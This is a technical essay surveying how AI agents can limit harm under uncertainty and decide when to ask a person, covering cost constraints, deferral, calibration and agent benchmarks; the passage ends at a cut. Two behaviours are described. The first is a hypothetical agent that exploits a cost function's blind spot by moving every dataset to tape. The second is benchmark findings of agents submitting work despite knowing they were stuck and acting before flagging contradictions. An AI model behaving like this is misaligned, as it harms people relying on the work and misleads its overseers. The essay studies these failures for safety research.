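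In a POMDP without a limit on expected harm, the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal in whatever situation the agent has reached. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and most planning algorithms rely on it to solve a long problem in pieces. But when the limit applies to the average over all possible readings, the right decision after one reading depends on what the agent would have done after the others.

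Replanning is also expensive. A rover that approaches tunnel A and then replans does worse than one that goes round from the start. In simulations of this cave, an algorithm that followed its original plan earned 12.00 on average, the same algorithm with replanning at every step earned 6.12, and going round earned 10.00. (The simulated sensor was right 85% of the time, which leaves the average cost of always going in at 5.)

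Whether the original plan is wrong depends on who suffers the harm. If one company owns a thousand rovers and pays for all the wheels, it should prefer a reward of 12 to a reward of 10 at the same average cost. But if the limit is meant to protect someone in each run, a person harmed in one run doesn't benefit from the lower harm in the others. Under the 1% limit in the dataset example, a team whose log gave mixed results has about a 1.9% chance of losing data it needs, while a team with two clean checks has a 0.7% chance.

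### The same averaging in robots and language models

Schmid and colleagues found a related effect in simulated robots that had to reach a target with a probability of at least 60% while using as little energy as possible. The standard method met the requirement by hardly moving in many of the runs it was allowed to fail. In their simplest test, failed runs used 0.96 units of energy on average, while successful runs used 16.38. The robots could see their own position, so partial observability was not the cause.

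Their remedy is to exclude the energy used in failed runs from the total, so that giving up no longer saves anything. This reduced the energy used in successful runs in all four test environments, by 1% in the simplest and by 24% in a field of scattered obstacles. Failed runs used more energy, because they were now genuine attempts.

Developers of language models use the same kind of limit in training. *Safe RLHF* (2023) limits the expected cost of responses, because the goal of making every response harmless is hard to guarantee, and enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier. A separate model, trained on human judgements of harmfulness, assigns each response a cost, and a response with a cost of 0 or less counts as safe.

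Costs can be negative here, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers two prompts with costs of -10 and 5. The average is -2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe. They also took a model whose average cost was already below the limit, though about half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, because the model already met that limit.

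Peng and colleagues replace each cost C with max(C, 0), so that a safe response counts as 0 and can't offset an unsafe one. The example then has an average of 2.5, and training continues to push against the second response. In the experiment, this reduced the number of unsafe responses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises a different objection to the Lagrangian method, which is that it doesn't guarantee both safety and the best possible reward. It uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. It keeps the average because, it argues, enforcing the limit on every response would make training brittle. Safe responses can therefore still offset unsafe ones, and a batch with costs of -10 and 5 would incur no penalty.

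### Limits that hold after every history

Ho and colleagues repair the cave example by checking the limit again after every history of actions and observations that the policy can produce. The expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must never exceed ĉ. They call the result a recursively constrained POMDP. The agent can keep track of the limit as an allowance d, which starts at ĉ and changes after each action:

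d(next) = (d(now) − C(b, a)) ÷ γ

C(b, a) is the expected cost of action a under the current belief b. Dividing by γ adjusts for discounting, since later costs count for less.

In the cave, the allowance after a "rocky" reading is still 5, but going in has an expected cost of 8, so a policy of going in regardless of the reading is no longer allowed. The best remaining policy is to go round from the start, so the repair lowers the reward from 12 to 10. In the dataset example, the agent may delete after two clean checks, when the expected cost is 1/145, but not after mixed results, when it is 1/10. Choosing at random whether to delete doesn't help, because the history includes the action chosen, and the allowance after a deletion would be negative. The reward falls from 0.63 to 0.576.

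Ho and colleagues prove that a recursively constrained POMDP has a deterministic optimal policy if at least one policy meets the limits. They also prove that Bellman's principle holds again if the agent treats its belief and its remaining allowance together as the state. A rover that replans with its current allowance therefore has no reason to change its plan.

They compared their algorithm with an established one that applies the limit only at the start. The third column of the table shows how often the established algorithm's allowance fell below zero, which never happened with the new algorithm.

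| Test | Reward, limit at the start only | Runs that overspent the allowance | Reward, limit after every history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 12.00 | 51% | 10.00 |
| Tiger problem with a cost for listening | -1.69 | 75% | -5.75 |
| Rock sampling, 201 states | 10.43 | 51% | 6.52 |
| Rock sampling, 3,201 states | 11.98 | 41% | 11.77 |
| Rock sampling, 12,545 states | 10.78 | 36% | 6.61 |
| Three tunnels | 1.61 | 50% | 1.03 |

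The loss of reward ranges from 2% to 39% in the tests with positive rewards. Some of the loss in larger problems may come from the new algorithm's slower search. With the limit set too high to have any effect, the new algorithm reached a reward of 15.3 in 1,000 seconds on the 3,201-state problem, where standard planners reached 24.0.

The allowance limits expected harm, so a single run can still go badly. A rover that goes in after a "clear" reading has a 20% chance of damage counted as 10 units of harm, which uses 2 units of its allowance. Ruling out such damage would mean allowing no risk, as a strict shield does.

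A hard budget is possible when the agent knows what each action costs. *Welfare Maximization Algorithm for Solving Budget-Constrained Multi-Component POMDPs* (Vora, Grussing and colleagues, 2023) plans inspections and repairs for the parts of a building. The state includes the money already spent, and planning stops when the remaining budget could not pay for another action. No run can overspend, even though the condition of the parts is uncertain. An agent could limit its spending on log checks this way. It could not limit lost data this way, because when it deletes a dataset it doesn't find out whether anyone needed it.

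*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) studies a similar limit for agents that see the state. It requires expected future harm to stay below a threshold that depends on the current state, regardless of the harm already done. An unlucky run can therefore exceed the original limit in total, which the shrinking allowance would prevent. Their limit suits a service that must remain reliable from any point onwards.

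Even when it can fully observe the state, such an agent needs memory. In one example, a process begins in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3, where a risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit on expected cost is 0 from state 1 and 1 from states 2 and 3. An agent that considers only the current state earns nothing, because it might have come from state 1 and so must never take the risky action. An agent that remembers its starting state can take the action after state 2 and earns γ/2 on average.

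Surprisingly, memory also makes the computation easier, even though the number of possible histories grows exponentially. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard. If the policy can use memory and may exceed each threshold by a small margin, their algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best reward in polynomial time. It first computes which combinations of future reward and cost are achievable from each state. While acting, the agent stores a single target combination and updates it at each step, so it never needs the full history.

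### Learning with a short memory

The methods so far mostly assume that the planner knows the probabilities. Zaccaria and colleagues prove guarantees for an agent that must learn from experience while obeying a cost limit. They treat each possible window of the last l actions and l + 1 observations as if it were a visible state. The algorithm alternates between shifting the policy towards actions with a high value of reward minus λ times cost and updating the weight λ, which it raises if the policy's estimated cost is over the limit and lowers otherwise.

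The guarantee depends on the influence of the past fading at a steady rate, an assumption called filter stability. When any two histories are extended by the same action and observation, the distance between the resulting beliefs must shrink to at most 1 − κ times what it was, for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. The dataset example violates this assumption. If one agent starts with a 0.1 probability that the dataset is in use and another with 0.5, and both then see activity in the log, their probabilities become 0.31 and 0.8, so the distance grows from 0.4 to 0.49.

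If the assumption holds, the expected total reward of a policy in the window model differs from its true value by at most

2(1 − κ)ˡ ÷ (1 − γ)²

when the reward in each step lies between 0 and 1. The same bound applies to the cost. With γ = 0.9 it becomes 200 × (1 − κ)ˡ. If κ is 0.5, a window of ten steps gives an error of at most 0.195, on a scale where the largest possible total is 10. A window of four steps gives a bound of 12.5, which is no guarantee at all. If κ is only 0.1, the window needs 66 steps to bring the bound below 0.2.

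Long windows take a lot of computation, though. With four actions and five observations, there are 800,000 full windows of four steps and about 51 trillion of ten.

The error affects safety as well as reward, since a policy that meets the limit in the window model may exceed it in reality. Zaccaria and colleagues therefore suggest training with a lower limit, reduced by the size of the error bound. Every policy that meets the lower limit in the window model then meets the true one, though this sacrifices some reward. Their guarantee for the learning algorithm is weaker, because it covers only the average over all the policies the algorithm produces during training. A single policy may exceed the limit, including the last one, which a developer would probably deploy.

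Their experiments use a grid of 7 × 7 cells that an agent has to cross to reach a goal. It cannot see its position and gets one of five rough signals, such as "edge" or "near-hazard". Its moves sometimes go astray. It earns 1 for each step spent at the goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe cell. The limit on expected discounted cost is 0.692. The researchers computed three reference policies with full knowledge of the probabilities:

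| Reference policy | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| With the limit, position hidden | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Without the limit, position hidden | 3.898 | 1.302 |
| With the limit, position visible | 4.162 | 0.692 |

The first and last policies obey the same limit and differ only in what the agent can see. The difference of 0.736 is therefore how much the agent loses by not knowing where it is, which Zaccaria and colleagues call the "price of partial observability". The first value comes from an approximate planner, so the true difference may be slightly smaller. Removing the limit gains the agent 0.472, which is less than it gains from seeing its position. An agent with poor information has to stay further from danger to meet the same limit, and in this grid it tends to go along the boundary and avoid the central corridor.

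The learned policies came close to the first reference value in reward but exceeded the cost limit. After 10,000 rounds of training with a window of four steps, the average reward was 3.329 and the average cost was 0.237 over the limit. With no memory beyond the current signal, the reward was 1.599 and the cost was 0.682 over.

### Harm that the cost function leaves out

All these methods limit a number that somebody has defined. In the grid, that number is the count of steps in unsafe cells, and nothing else the agent does adds to it. If the model gives a harm a cost of zero, the agent gets no penalty for it however large λ is, because λ × 0 = 0. A stricter limit, a longer window or a check after every history would not change this.

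A tight limit can even push an agent towards harms that the cost function leaves out. Suppose the agent in the dataset example can also move a dataset to offline tape. This frees the same space and earns the same reward as deleting it, but it stops any program that was reading the data. The cost function counts only destroyed data, so moving has a cost of 0. The agent now moves every dataset to tape without checking the log, and one move in ten breaks a program that somebody relies on. Its reward is 0.9, compared with 0.63 for the best policy that deletes within the 1% limit. Without the limit, the agent could have earned the same 0.9 by deleting, so the limit makes tape the better choice. Even with a limit of zero, the agent would still move every dataset to tape.

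A cost function can also measure the right kind of harm too coarsely. A function that assigned a cost of 1 to each deleted storage volume would have given the call that wiped PocketOS's data and backups the same cost as deleting an empty test volume.

When the cost is learned from human judgements, the limit depends on how well people judge harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors to *Safe RLHF*. One replaces the average limit with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs. These are better ways to limit the learned cost, but they don't change what it measures. If the people who label the responses see only text, they may rate a helpful-looking command as harmless when running it would delete a file that another team needs. The model then learns a low cost for that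 command, so its measured cost stays within the limit, and the error may go unnoticed until the other team complains.

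## When an agent should ask a person

Shields and cost limits leave the agent to choose alone among the remaining actions, but it can also ask a person. A POMDP treats asking as another action, with a penalty and some chance of a better result. In *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Armstrong-Crews and Veloso (2007) studied a model in which the world gives the agent no observations, but the agent can consult an oracle at any step, for a fixed penalty, and learn the exact state. The oracle may be a person or a very accurate sensor.

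Suppose the agent in the dataset example can propose the deletion to a reviewer who always knows whether the dataset is in use. Asking takes reviewer time, which we value at 0.2. With probability 1 − p the dataset is unused, the reviewer approves and the agent gains 1. Otherwise the reviewer refuses and nobody loses any data. The expected value of asking is therefore (1 − p) − 0.2 = 0.8 − p, compared with 1 − 51p for deleting without asking and 0 for keeping the dataset.

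Asking is better than deleting if 0.8 − p > 1 − 51p, which simplifies to p > 0.004. Asking is better than keeping the dataset if p < 0.8. So the agent should delete the dataset without asking if p is below 0.004, ask if p is between 0.004 and 0.8, and keep it without asking if p is above 0.8.

| Log checks so far | Probability that the dataset is in use | Deleting alone | Asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
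| Three showing activity | 64/73 | -43.71 | -0.08 | keep |
| None | 1/10 | -4.10 | 0.70 | ask |
| One clean | 1/37 | -0.38 | 0.77 | ask |
| Two clean | 1/145 | 0.65 | 0.79 | ask |
| Three clean | 1/577 | 0.91 | 0.80 | delete |

After three clean checks, the reviewer would prevent a loss of 50 once in 577 cases. That is worth about 0.09 per case, less than the 0.2 it costs to ask. (If further independent checks were free, the agent would run those instead of asking, so the rule matters when no new evidence is available.)

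Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to treat a patient or test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two threshold probabilities for a disease. A physician should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without further tests if it is above the upper one, and let the test result decide if it is in between. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* used a meeting scheduler called LookOut to discuss when software should act and when it should open a dialogue with the user.

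*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a formula for when agents built on language models should ask. If c is the loss from asking and w is the loss from a mistake, the agent should ask whenever its probability of being right is below 1 − c/w. This gives both boundaries in the dataset example. A wrong deletion loses 50, so the agent has to be 99.6% sure that the dataset is unused before deleting it without asking. Wrongly keeping the dataset only forgoes a gain of 1, so the agent can keep it without asking if it is 80% sure that the dataset is in use.

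### When the reviewer misses harmful actions

Suppose the reviewer stops only a share q of harmful deletions, the catch rate, and still never refuses a harmless one. A harmful deletion now gets through with probability p(1 − q), so asking pays

(1 − p) − 50p(1 − q) − 0.2

Compared with deleting without asking, asking gains 50pq and loses 0.2, so it is better if p > 0.004/q. It is better than keeping if p < 0.8/(51 − 50q). Some value of p satisfies both conditions only if 0.004/q < 0.8/(51 − 50q). Multiplying out gives 0.204 − 0.2q < 0.8q, so q must exceed 0.204. If the reviewer's q is lower than that, the agent should not ask at any value of p.

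| Catch rate | Asks when p is between | No checks | One clean check | Two clean checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.004 and 0.8 | ask | ask | ask |
| 90% | 0.0044 and 0.133 | ask | ask | ask |
| 50% | 0.008 and 0.031 | keep | ask | delete |
| 30% | 0.013 and 0.022 | keep | keep | delete |
| 20% | never | keep | keep | delete |

A lower catch rate mostly removes the riskier cases from those where the agent should ask. If the reviewer is perfect, the agent can propose deleting a dataset that is more likely than not in use, because the penalty for a refusal is only 0.2, but the same proposal would be too risky if the reviewer missed half of the harmful deletions.

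If a harmless action gains G, a harmful one loses L and asking reduces the payoff by c, the same steps give a required catch rate of q > c × (1/G + 1/L). Raising L from 50 to one million lowers the required catch rate only from 0.204 to 0.200, but it moves the asking zone to much smaller probabilities. With L at one million and a catch rate of 50%, the agent should ask only when p is below about two in a million, and otherwise keep the dataset. If the reviewer also refuses a share r of harmless deletions, q − r must exceed 0.204 when L is 50. A reviewer who refuses requests at random has equal q and r, so asking that reviewer is never worthwhile.

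### Confidence thresholds and selective prediction

The simplest way to apply the rule is to have the model state how likely it is to be right and ask a person when that figure is below a cutoff set by the two costs. But DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a steady bias in the model's confidence, in either direction, raises the average cost. In the dataset example, an agent that overestimates its chance of being right by two percentage points deletes without asking until p reaches 0.024, although deletion already loses on average once p exceeds 0.0196. A cutoff of 99.6% is also hard to check, because showing with 95% confidence that an agent is right that often would take about 750 test cases without an error.

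DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured where language models place the cutoff between acting and escalating. They gave eight models cases from records of real decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest kept a hotel booking. Each model predicted the outcome, then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for cases of that kind, and the cutoff was the accuracy at which a model switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting. The cutoff was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which belong to the same family. When the prompts left out the accuracy figure, the models' behaviour implied overconfidence in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

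Telling models how bad a mistake is compared with escalating helped some of them. If a mistake is four times as bad, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the correct choice in 62.0% of cases without being told this, in 63.9% when told, and in 78.8% when told and also allowed to reason at length. Training it on worked calculations raised the figure to 100%, even for film recommendations, which the training had left out. But when the prompt didn't give the model's accuracy, the trained model fell to about 84% because it made up an accuracy figure. The training seems to have taught it the arithmetic but not how often it is right.

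Selective prediction uses data to set the confidence cutoff below which a system abstains from answering. A developer scores the model's confidence on cases with known answers, then chooses a cutoff that keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a target. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that controls this error rate for language models.

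The target is an average, so it has the same weakness as a limit on average harm. Suppose nine deletions in ten follow three clean log checks and the tenth follows only one. The overall error rate is about 0.4%, which meets a 1% target, but the deletions that follow one check lose 0.38 on average. Selective prediction also doesn't account for what happens to the cases it hands over. If the person who receives them is wrong about them more often than the model would be, abstaining makes the outcome worse.

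### Training a model to know when the person will do better

Learning to defer takes the person's ability into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a model on past cases labeled with both the correct answer and an expert's answer. For a new case, the model either answers or defers to the expert. In effect, it estimates how good the expert is at each kind of case, whereas the calculation above used one catch rate for all of them.

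They do this by adding "defer" to the list of possible answers and training with the loss

−log P(correct answer) − [expert was right] × log P(defer)

The bracket is 1 if the expert was right on that case and 0 if not. Every case pushes the model towards the correct answer, and the cases the expert got right also push it towards deferring. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best possible solution defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer.

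Training a model alone and then giving each decision to the model or the expert, whichever has the higher estimated confidence, can work less well than training the model together with the deferral rule. Mozannar and Sontag show this with a constructed example in which the cases fall into two groups and the expert is always right about the larger one. A simple model trained alone on both groups fits neither, while one trained together with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and specialise in the smaller one.

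The method depends on records of how this particular expert decides. If a new reviewer takes over, or the old one gets tired, the learned rule no longer describes the person reviewing. Rare harms also make the catch rate hard to estimate. Among datasets with two clean log checks, only one in 145 is in use, so a thousand reviewed proposals would include only about seven harmful ones. The best reason to defer is often that the expert may have information the model doesn't, but the model can learn this only indirectly, from the kinds of cases in which the expert did well.

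### Asking when several actions remain plausible

An agent can also use the conformal methods that set a shield's margin of error to decide when to ask a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the robot should ask which one they mean.

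1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model assigns each option a probability, which need not be accurate.
3. The researchers had previously done the same for 400 scenarios with known correct answers and recorded the probability that the model gave the correct option each time. From these they choose a cutoff that the correct option would pass in the desired share of cases, such as 85%.
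4. In a new scenario, the system keeps every option above the cutoff. If one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose among them.

For tasks with several steps, the method scores each calibration scenario by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence. If the model is poor at judging its options, the cutoff falls, more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. GPT-3.5, an older model, favoured options D and E regardless of their content. The robot still reached the 85% target with it, but needed help in 86% of trials, compared with 67% with PaLM-2L, a better model.

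In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food, the target was to complete 75% of tasks. KnowNo completed 74% and asked for help at 58% of steps. A simpler rule, which added options until their probabilities reached a set total, completed 72% and asked at 72% of steps. Without help, the robot completed 38%. Although KnowNo asked at fewer steps than the simpler rule, it still asked at least once in 92% of trials, so someone had to be available almost all the time.

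The guarantee assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, that the person answers correctly, and that new scenarios resemble the calibration scenarios. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) relaxes the last condition by giving more weight to calibration questions that are similar in meaning to the new one. On a standard set of exam questions, this kept the promised coverage better than the ordinary method when the subject changed, but it can only reweight questions that have already been collected.

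The target also counts all failures equally, so a robot with an 85% success target might ask about a bowl but not about a deletion. In the dataset example, the failure rate would have to be 0.4%. With fewer than 249 calibration cases, the method could not rule out any option at that level, so the agent would always ask.

KnowNo gives the person a short list of options. An agent that asks open questions also has to choose which question to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains a model to choose by scoring each question after the simulated user replies. The score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the reply makes the correct answer, according to a fixed reference model. If a user asks for a company's loss carryforward and the table covers both 2018 and 2019, a question about the year scores well. The score measures information, which is not exactly the value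 of asking, because even a very informative reply can leave the best action unchanged.

### How well agents judge their own chances

All these methods work better if a model's confidence at least separates its successes from its failures. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. They asked each of three models to estimate whether an agent built on the same model would succeed. After inspecting the finished work, the models were far too confident:

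| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A developer can correct a uniform error by rescaling the agent's estimates of success, and for GPT-5.2 Codex this reduced the average calibration error to 0.01. But rescaling does not change how the estimates rank the tasks, and that ranking was poor. A randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure only 51% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An agent that asks a person whenever its estimate falls below a threshold would therefore refer cases almost at random.

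Estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than later ones, though the differences could be due to chance. Seeing a plausible solution probably raises a model's confidence. Asking the models to look for bugs before estimating helped Gemini and Claude tell successes from failures, but it only lowered GPT's estimates for both. Claude's confidence fell during the work in 97% of its runs, by almost as much in failed runs as in successful ones. A second model would not have been a good substitute for a person either. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

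*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that accurate confidence at each step is not enough to determine how likely an agent is to complete the whole task. Suppose an agent is 90% confident at each of ten steps and is right 90% of the time at each. It completes about 35% of tasks if its errors are independent, but 90% if they all occur in the same tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent's early confidence can predict failure. *Last Step Matters* (2026) concludes that early uncertainty can't predict failure in long tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent by rewarding its stated confidence according to how the task turned out. After training, the agent's early confidence helped identify which tasks it tends to fail, but not which of several attempts at the same task would fail. The training didn't make it worse at the tasks.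 The clear results come from small models in two text-based games. The two papers' findings are compatible if an untrained agent's early doubts are mostly noise.

### Whether agents ask at the right moment

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary facts in each. Agents could put questions to a simulated colleague, who answered only if a question targeted one of these gaps. Most gaps became apparent only after an agent had started work. On the database tasks, the results over three attempts were:

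| Model | Solved with all facts given | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

No model solved more than 9.4% of the programming tasks. The test is deliberately harsh, since an agent that closes three gaps out of four still fails, but the columns on questions show that the models missed many gaps. The GPT models rarely asked. Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. When Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model with a reward for relevant questions, it got better at asking and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped on programming tasks.

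An agent should also stop when there is a reason not to act at all. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask in the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were correct on 80.6% of the versions that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for refusing or asking. When the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's output. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

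Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how delays in getting clarification affect an agent's work. They left one piece of information out of each instruction and supplied it at a fixed point in the work, whether or not the agent asked. They argue that an answer can't be worth more than the share of the work that doesn't yet depend on it. On a set of short tasks that test how well agents use external tools, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.40 when the goal was unclear and never clarified. It rose to 0.78 when the clarification came a tenth of the way through, but only to 0.50 at three tenths, and by seven tenths the clarification made no difference. Information about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway, but did more harm than good near the end. In a separate test where agents could ask freely,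 GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first questions from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, too late for an unclear goal.

A late handover also makes the job harder for the person who takes over. In a field experiment at Alibaba, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) compared customer service chats that an AI agent passed to a human worker with similar chats that people handled throughout. When the agent handed over because of a technical limitation, the chats took 19.1% longer but were just as good. Once the customer's mood had deteriorated, human workers were much less able to restore service quality.

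### Confident about what it has not seen

A confidence threshold makes an agent ask only when the agent itself has doubts. Suppose the access log repeats the same error every time the agent checks it, so p stays at 1/37 after any number of clean results. An agent that treats the checks as independent believes p has fallen to 1/577 after three, so it deletes without asking. On average, it loses 0.38, whereas asking would have gained 0.77.

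The agent needs some probability that its evidence does not cover the case, and that is hard to estimate from the evidence it has. A stricter threshold doesn't solve this problem, because nine clean checks would bring the agent's estimate below one in two million. Better calibration on past cases doesn't solve it either if those cases came from teams whose programs all appear in the log.

Someone else can supply it through a rule based on the action rather than the agent's confidence, such as always asking before a permanent deletion. After three clean checks, this rule raises the expected loss per dataset by 0.11 if the checks were independent and lowers it by 1.15 if the repeated checks added nothing. The rule is worthwhile if the chance that they added nothing is more than about 9%, which seems a low threshold for an engineer who has never tested the log against known users.

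Current agents don't seem to apply such a rule on their own. Liu and colleagues took pairs in which a model had completed the version that called for action, and counted how often it also held back in the other version. The model held back in 57.2% of pairs where the task would change something and 58.6% of pairs where the task only produced a report. Under a rule that always requires asking, an agent does not ask less as it gains experience. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that without further assumptions an agent must either keep asking constantly or be almost certain to cause irreparable harm.

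## Learning a task with a limited number of questions

An agent that must always ask before permanently deleting data never takes over the work. It could instead learn from each answer and ask less often over time. But most learning algorithms also rely on making mistakes, and deleting the wrong dataset cannot be undone.

### Why trial and error fails when mistakes are permanent

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when it cannot, using a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, neither of which it has tried. One leads to a high reward in every later step and the other to a low reward, and neither can be undone. The agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. If it picks at random, it has a 50%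 chance of being stuck with the low reward, and it cannot use what it learns from the mistake.

Much of the theory avoids this problem. Some proofs assume that someone resets the agent at regular intervals, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. Still others compare the agent's performance only with the best achievable from the states it has reached. By that standard, an agent trapped where all its actions are equally bad performs perfectly.

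Prior knowledge can help an agent explore safely. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method in which the agent starts with a cautious policy that already meets a cost limit. Before each new action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then returning to the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the limit, it switches to the cautious policy. Wendl, As and colleagues prove that the agent meets the limit in every episode with high probability, but they assume that it is reset after each episode. A reset can return a robot to its starting position, but it would not restore a deleted dataset.

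The other way out is a person who can be asked, whom Plaut and colleagues call a mentor.

### Learning from a mentor's answers

In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues define a catastrophe as any harm that nobody can repair. In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs over all rounds is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never sees these payoffs, since in reality people see whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. Regret measures how much worse the agent does than the mentor:

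regret = log(product of the mentor's payoffs) − log(product of the agent's payoffs)

Most learning theory requires only that the average regret per round fall to zero. Here the total regret has to fall to zero as the number of rounds grows, because small risks add up, as in the earlier example of 100 deletions under the 5% rule.

To learn anything from the mentor, the agent must be able to apply an answer to more than one situation. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalisation", meaning that knowledge carries over between similar states. If π is the mentor's policy and s and s′ are two states, then

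|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

for some fixed number L. So if the agent is in state s and copies what the mentor did in s′, it is almost as safe as if it had done what the mentor would do in s, provided that the two are close. If a doctor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for example, ignoring a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location is probably safe too.

This assumption alone does not allow the agent to stop asking. Suppose that situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one gives the agent no information about the other sections. With L = 1, local generalisation lets the wrong action's risk of catastrophe rise from zero at the edges of a section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The agent faces a million situations and asks 1,000 questions. It asks nothing in at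 least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. Its probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor runs no risk. The general proof follows the same pattern, with the number of sections growing faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of situations.

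The example works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive result assumes that this policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Suppose the mentor deletes every dataset older than a cutoff that the agent doesn't know. No such policy deletes the newer of two datasets and keeps the older one, so this class has a VC dimension of 1. In the example with sections, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

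If the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated in any one region, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm brings both the total regret and the rate of questions to zero as the number of rounds grows. The same holds for situations that an adversary picks freely, if the class also has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure. The algorithm weights the candidate policies by how often they have agreed with the mentor and proposes an action on that basis. It asks the mentor in two cases:

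- It asks when the situation is unfamiliar, meaning that no earlier answer recommending the proposed action came from a situation within a distance ε.
- It also asks at random, at a low rate, in familiar situations.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the familiarity test limits the damage from each mistake because the agent copies answers only from nearby situations.

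The agent needs to keep asking in familiar situations because nobody corrects it when it doesn't ask. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes this problem in an agent that learns its own accuracy only from the cases it passes to an expert. Suppose the agent asks about five datasets without checking the log, and all five turn out to be unused. This happens 59% of the time when one in ten datasets is in use. If the agent concludes from this record that it is always right, it stops asking and never receives the answers that would correct its estimate.

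The remedy in the 2026 paper is for the agent to act on a cautious lower estimate of its accuracy, which would be about 55% after five successes out of five (at 95% confidence). The extra loss compared with an agent that knew its accuracy from the start grows only logarithmically with the number of cases, as long as the true accuracy is not right at the threshold for asking. But the agent also uses this estimate to calculate how much is lost by taking up a busy expert's time, so a low value can lead it to handle cases that it should have passed on.

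### Earning reward as well as avoiding ruin

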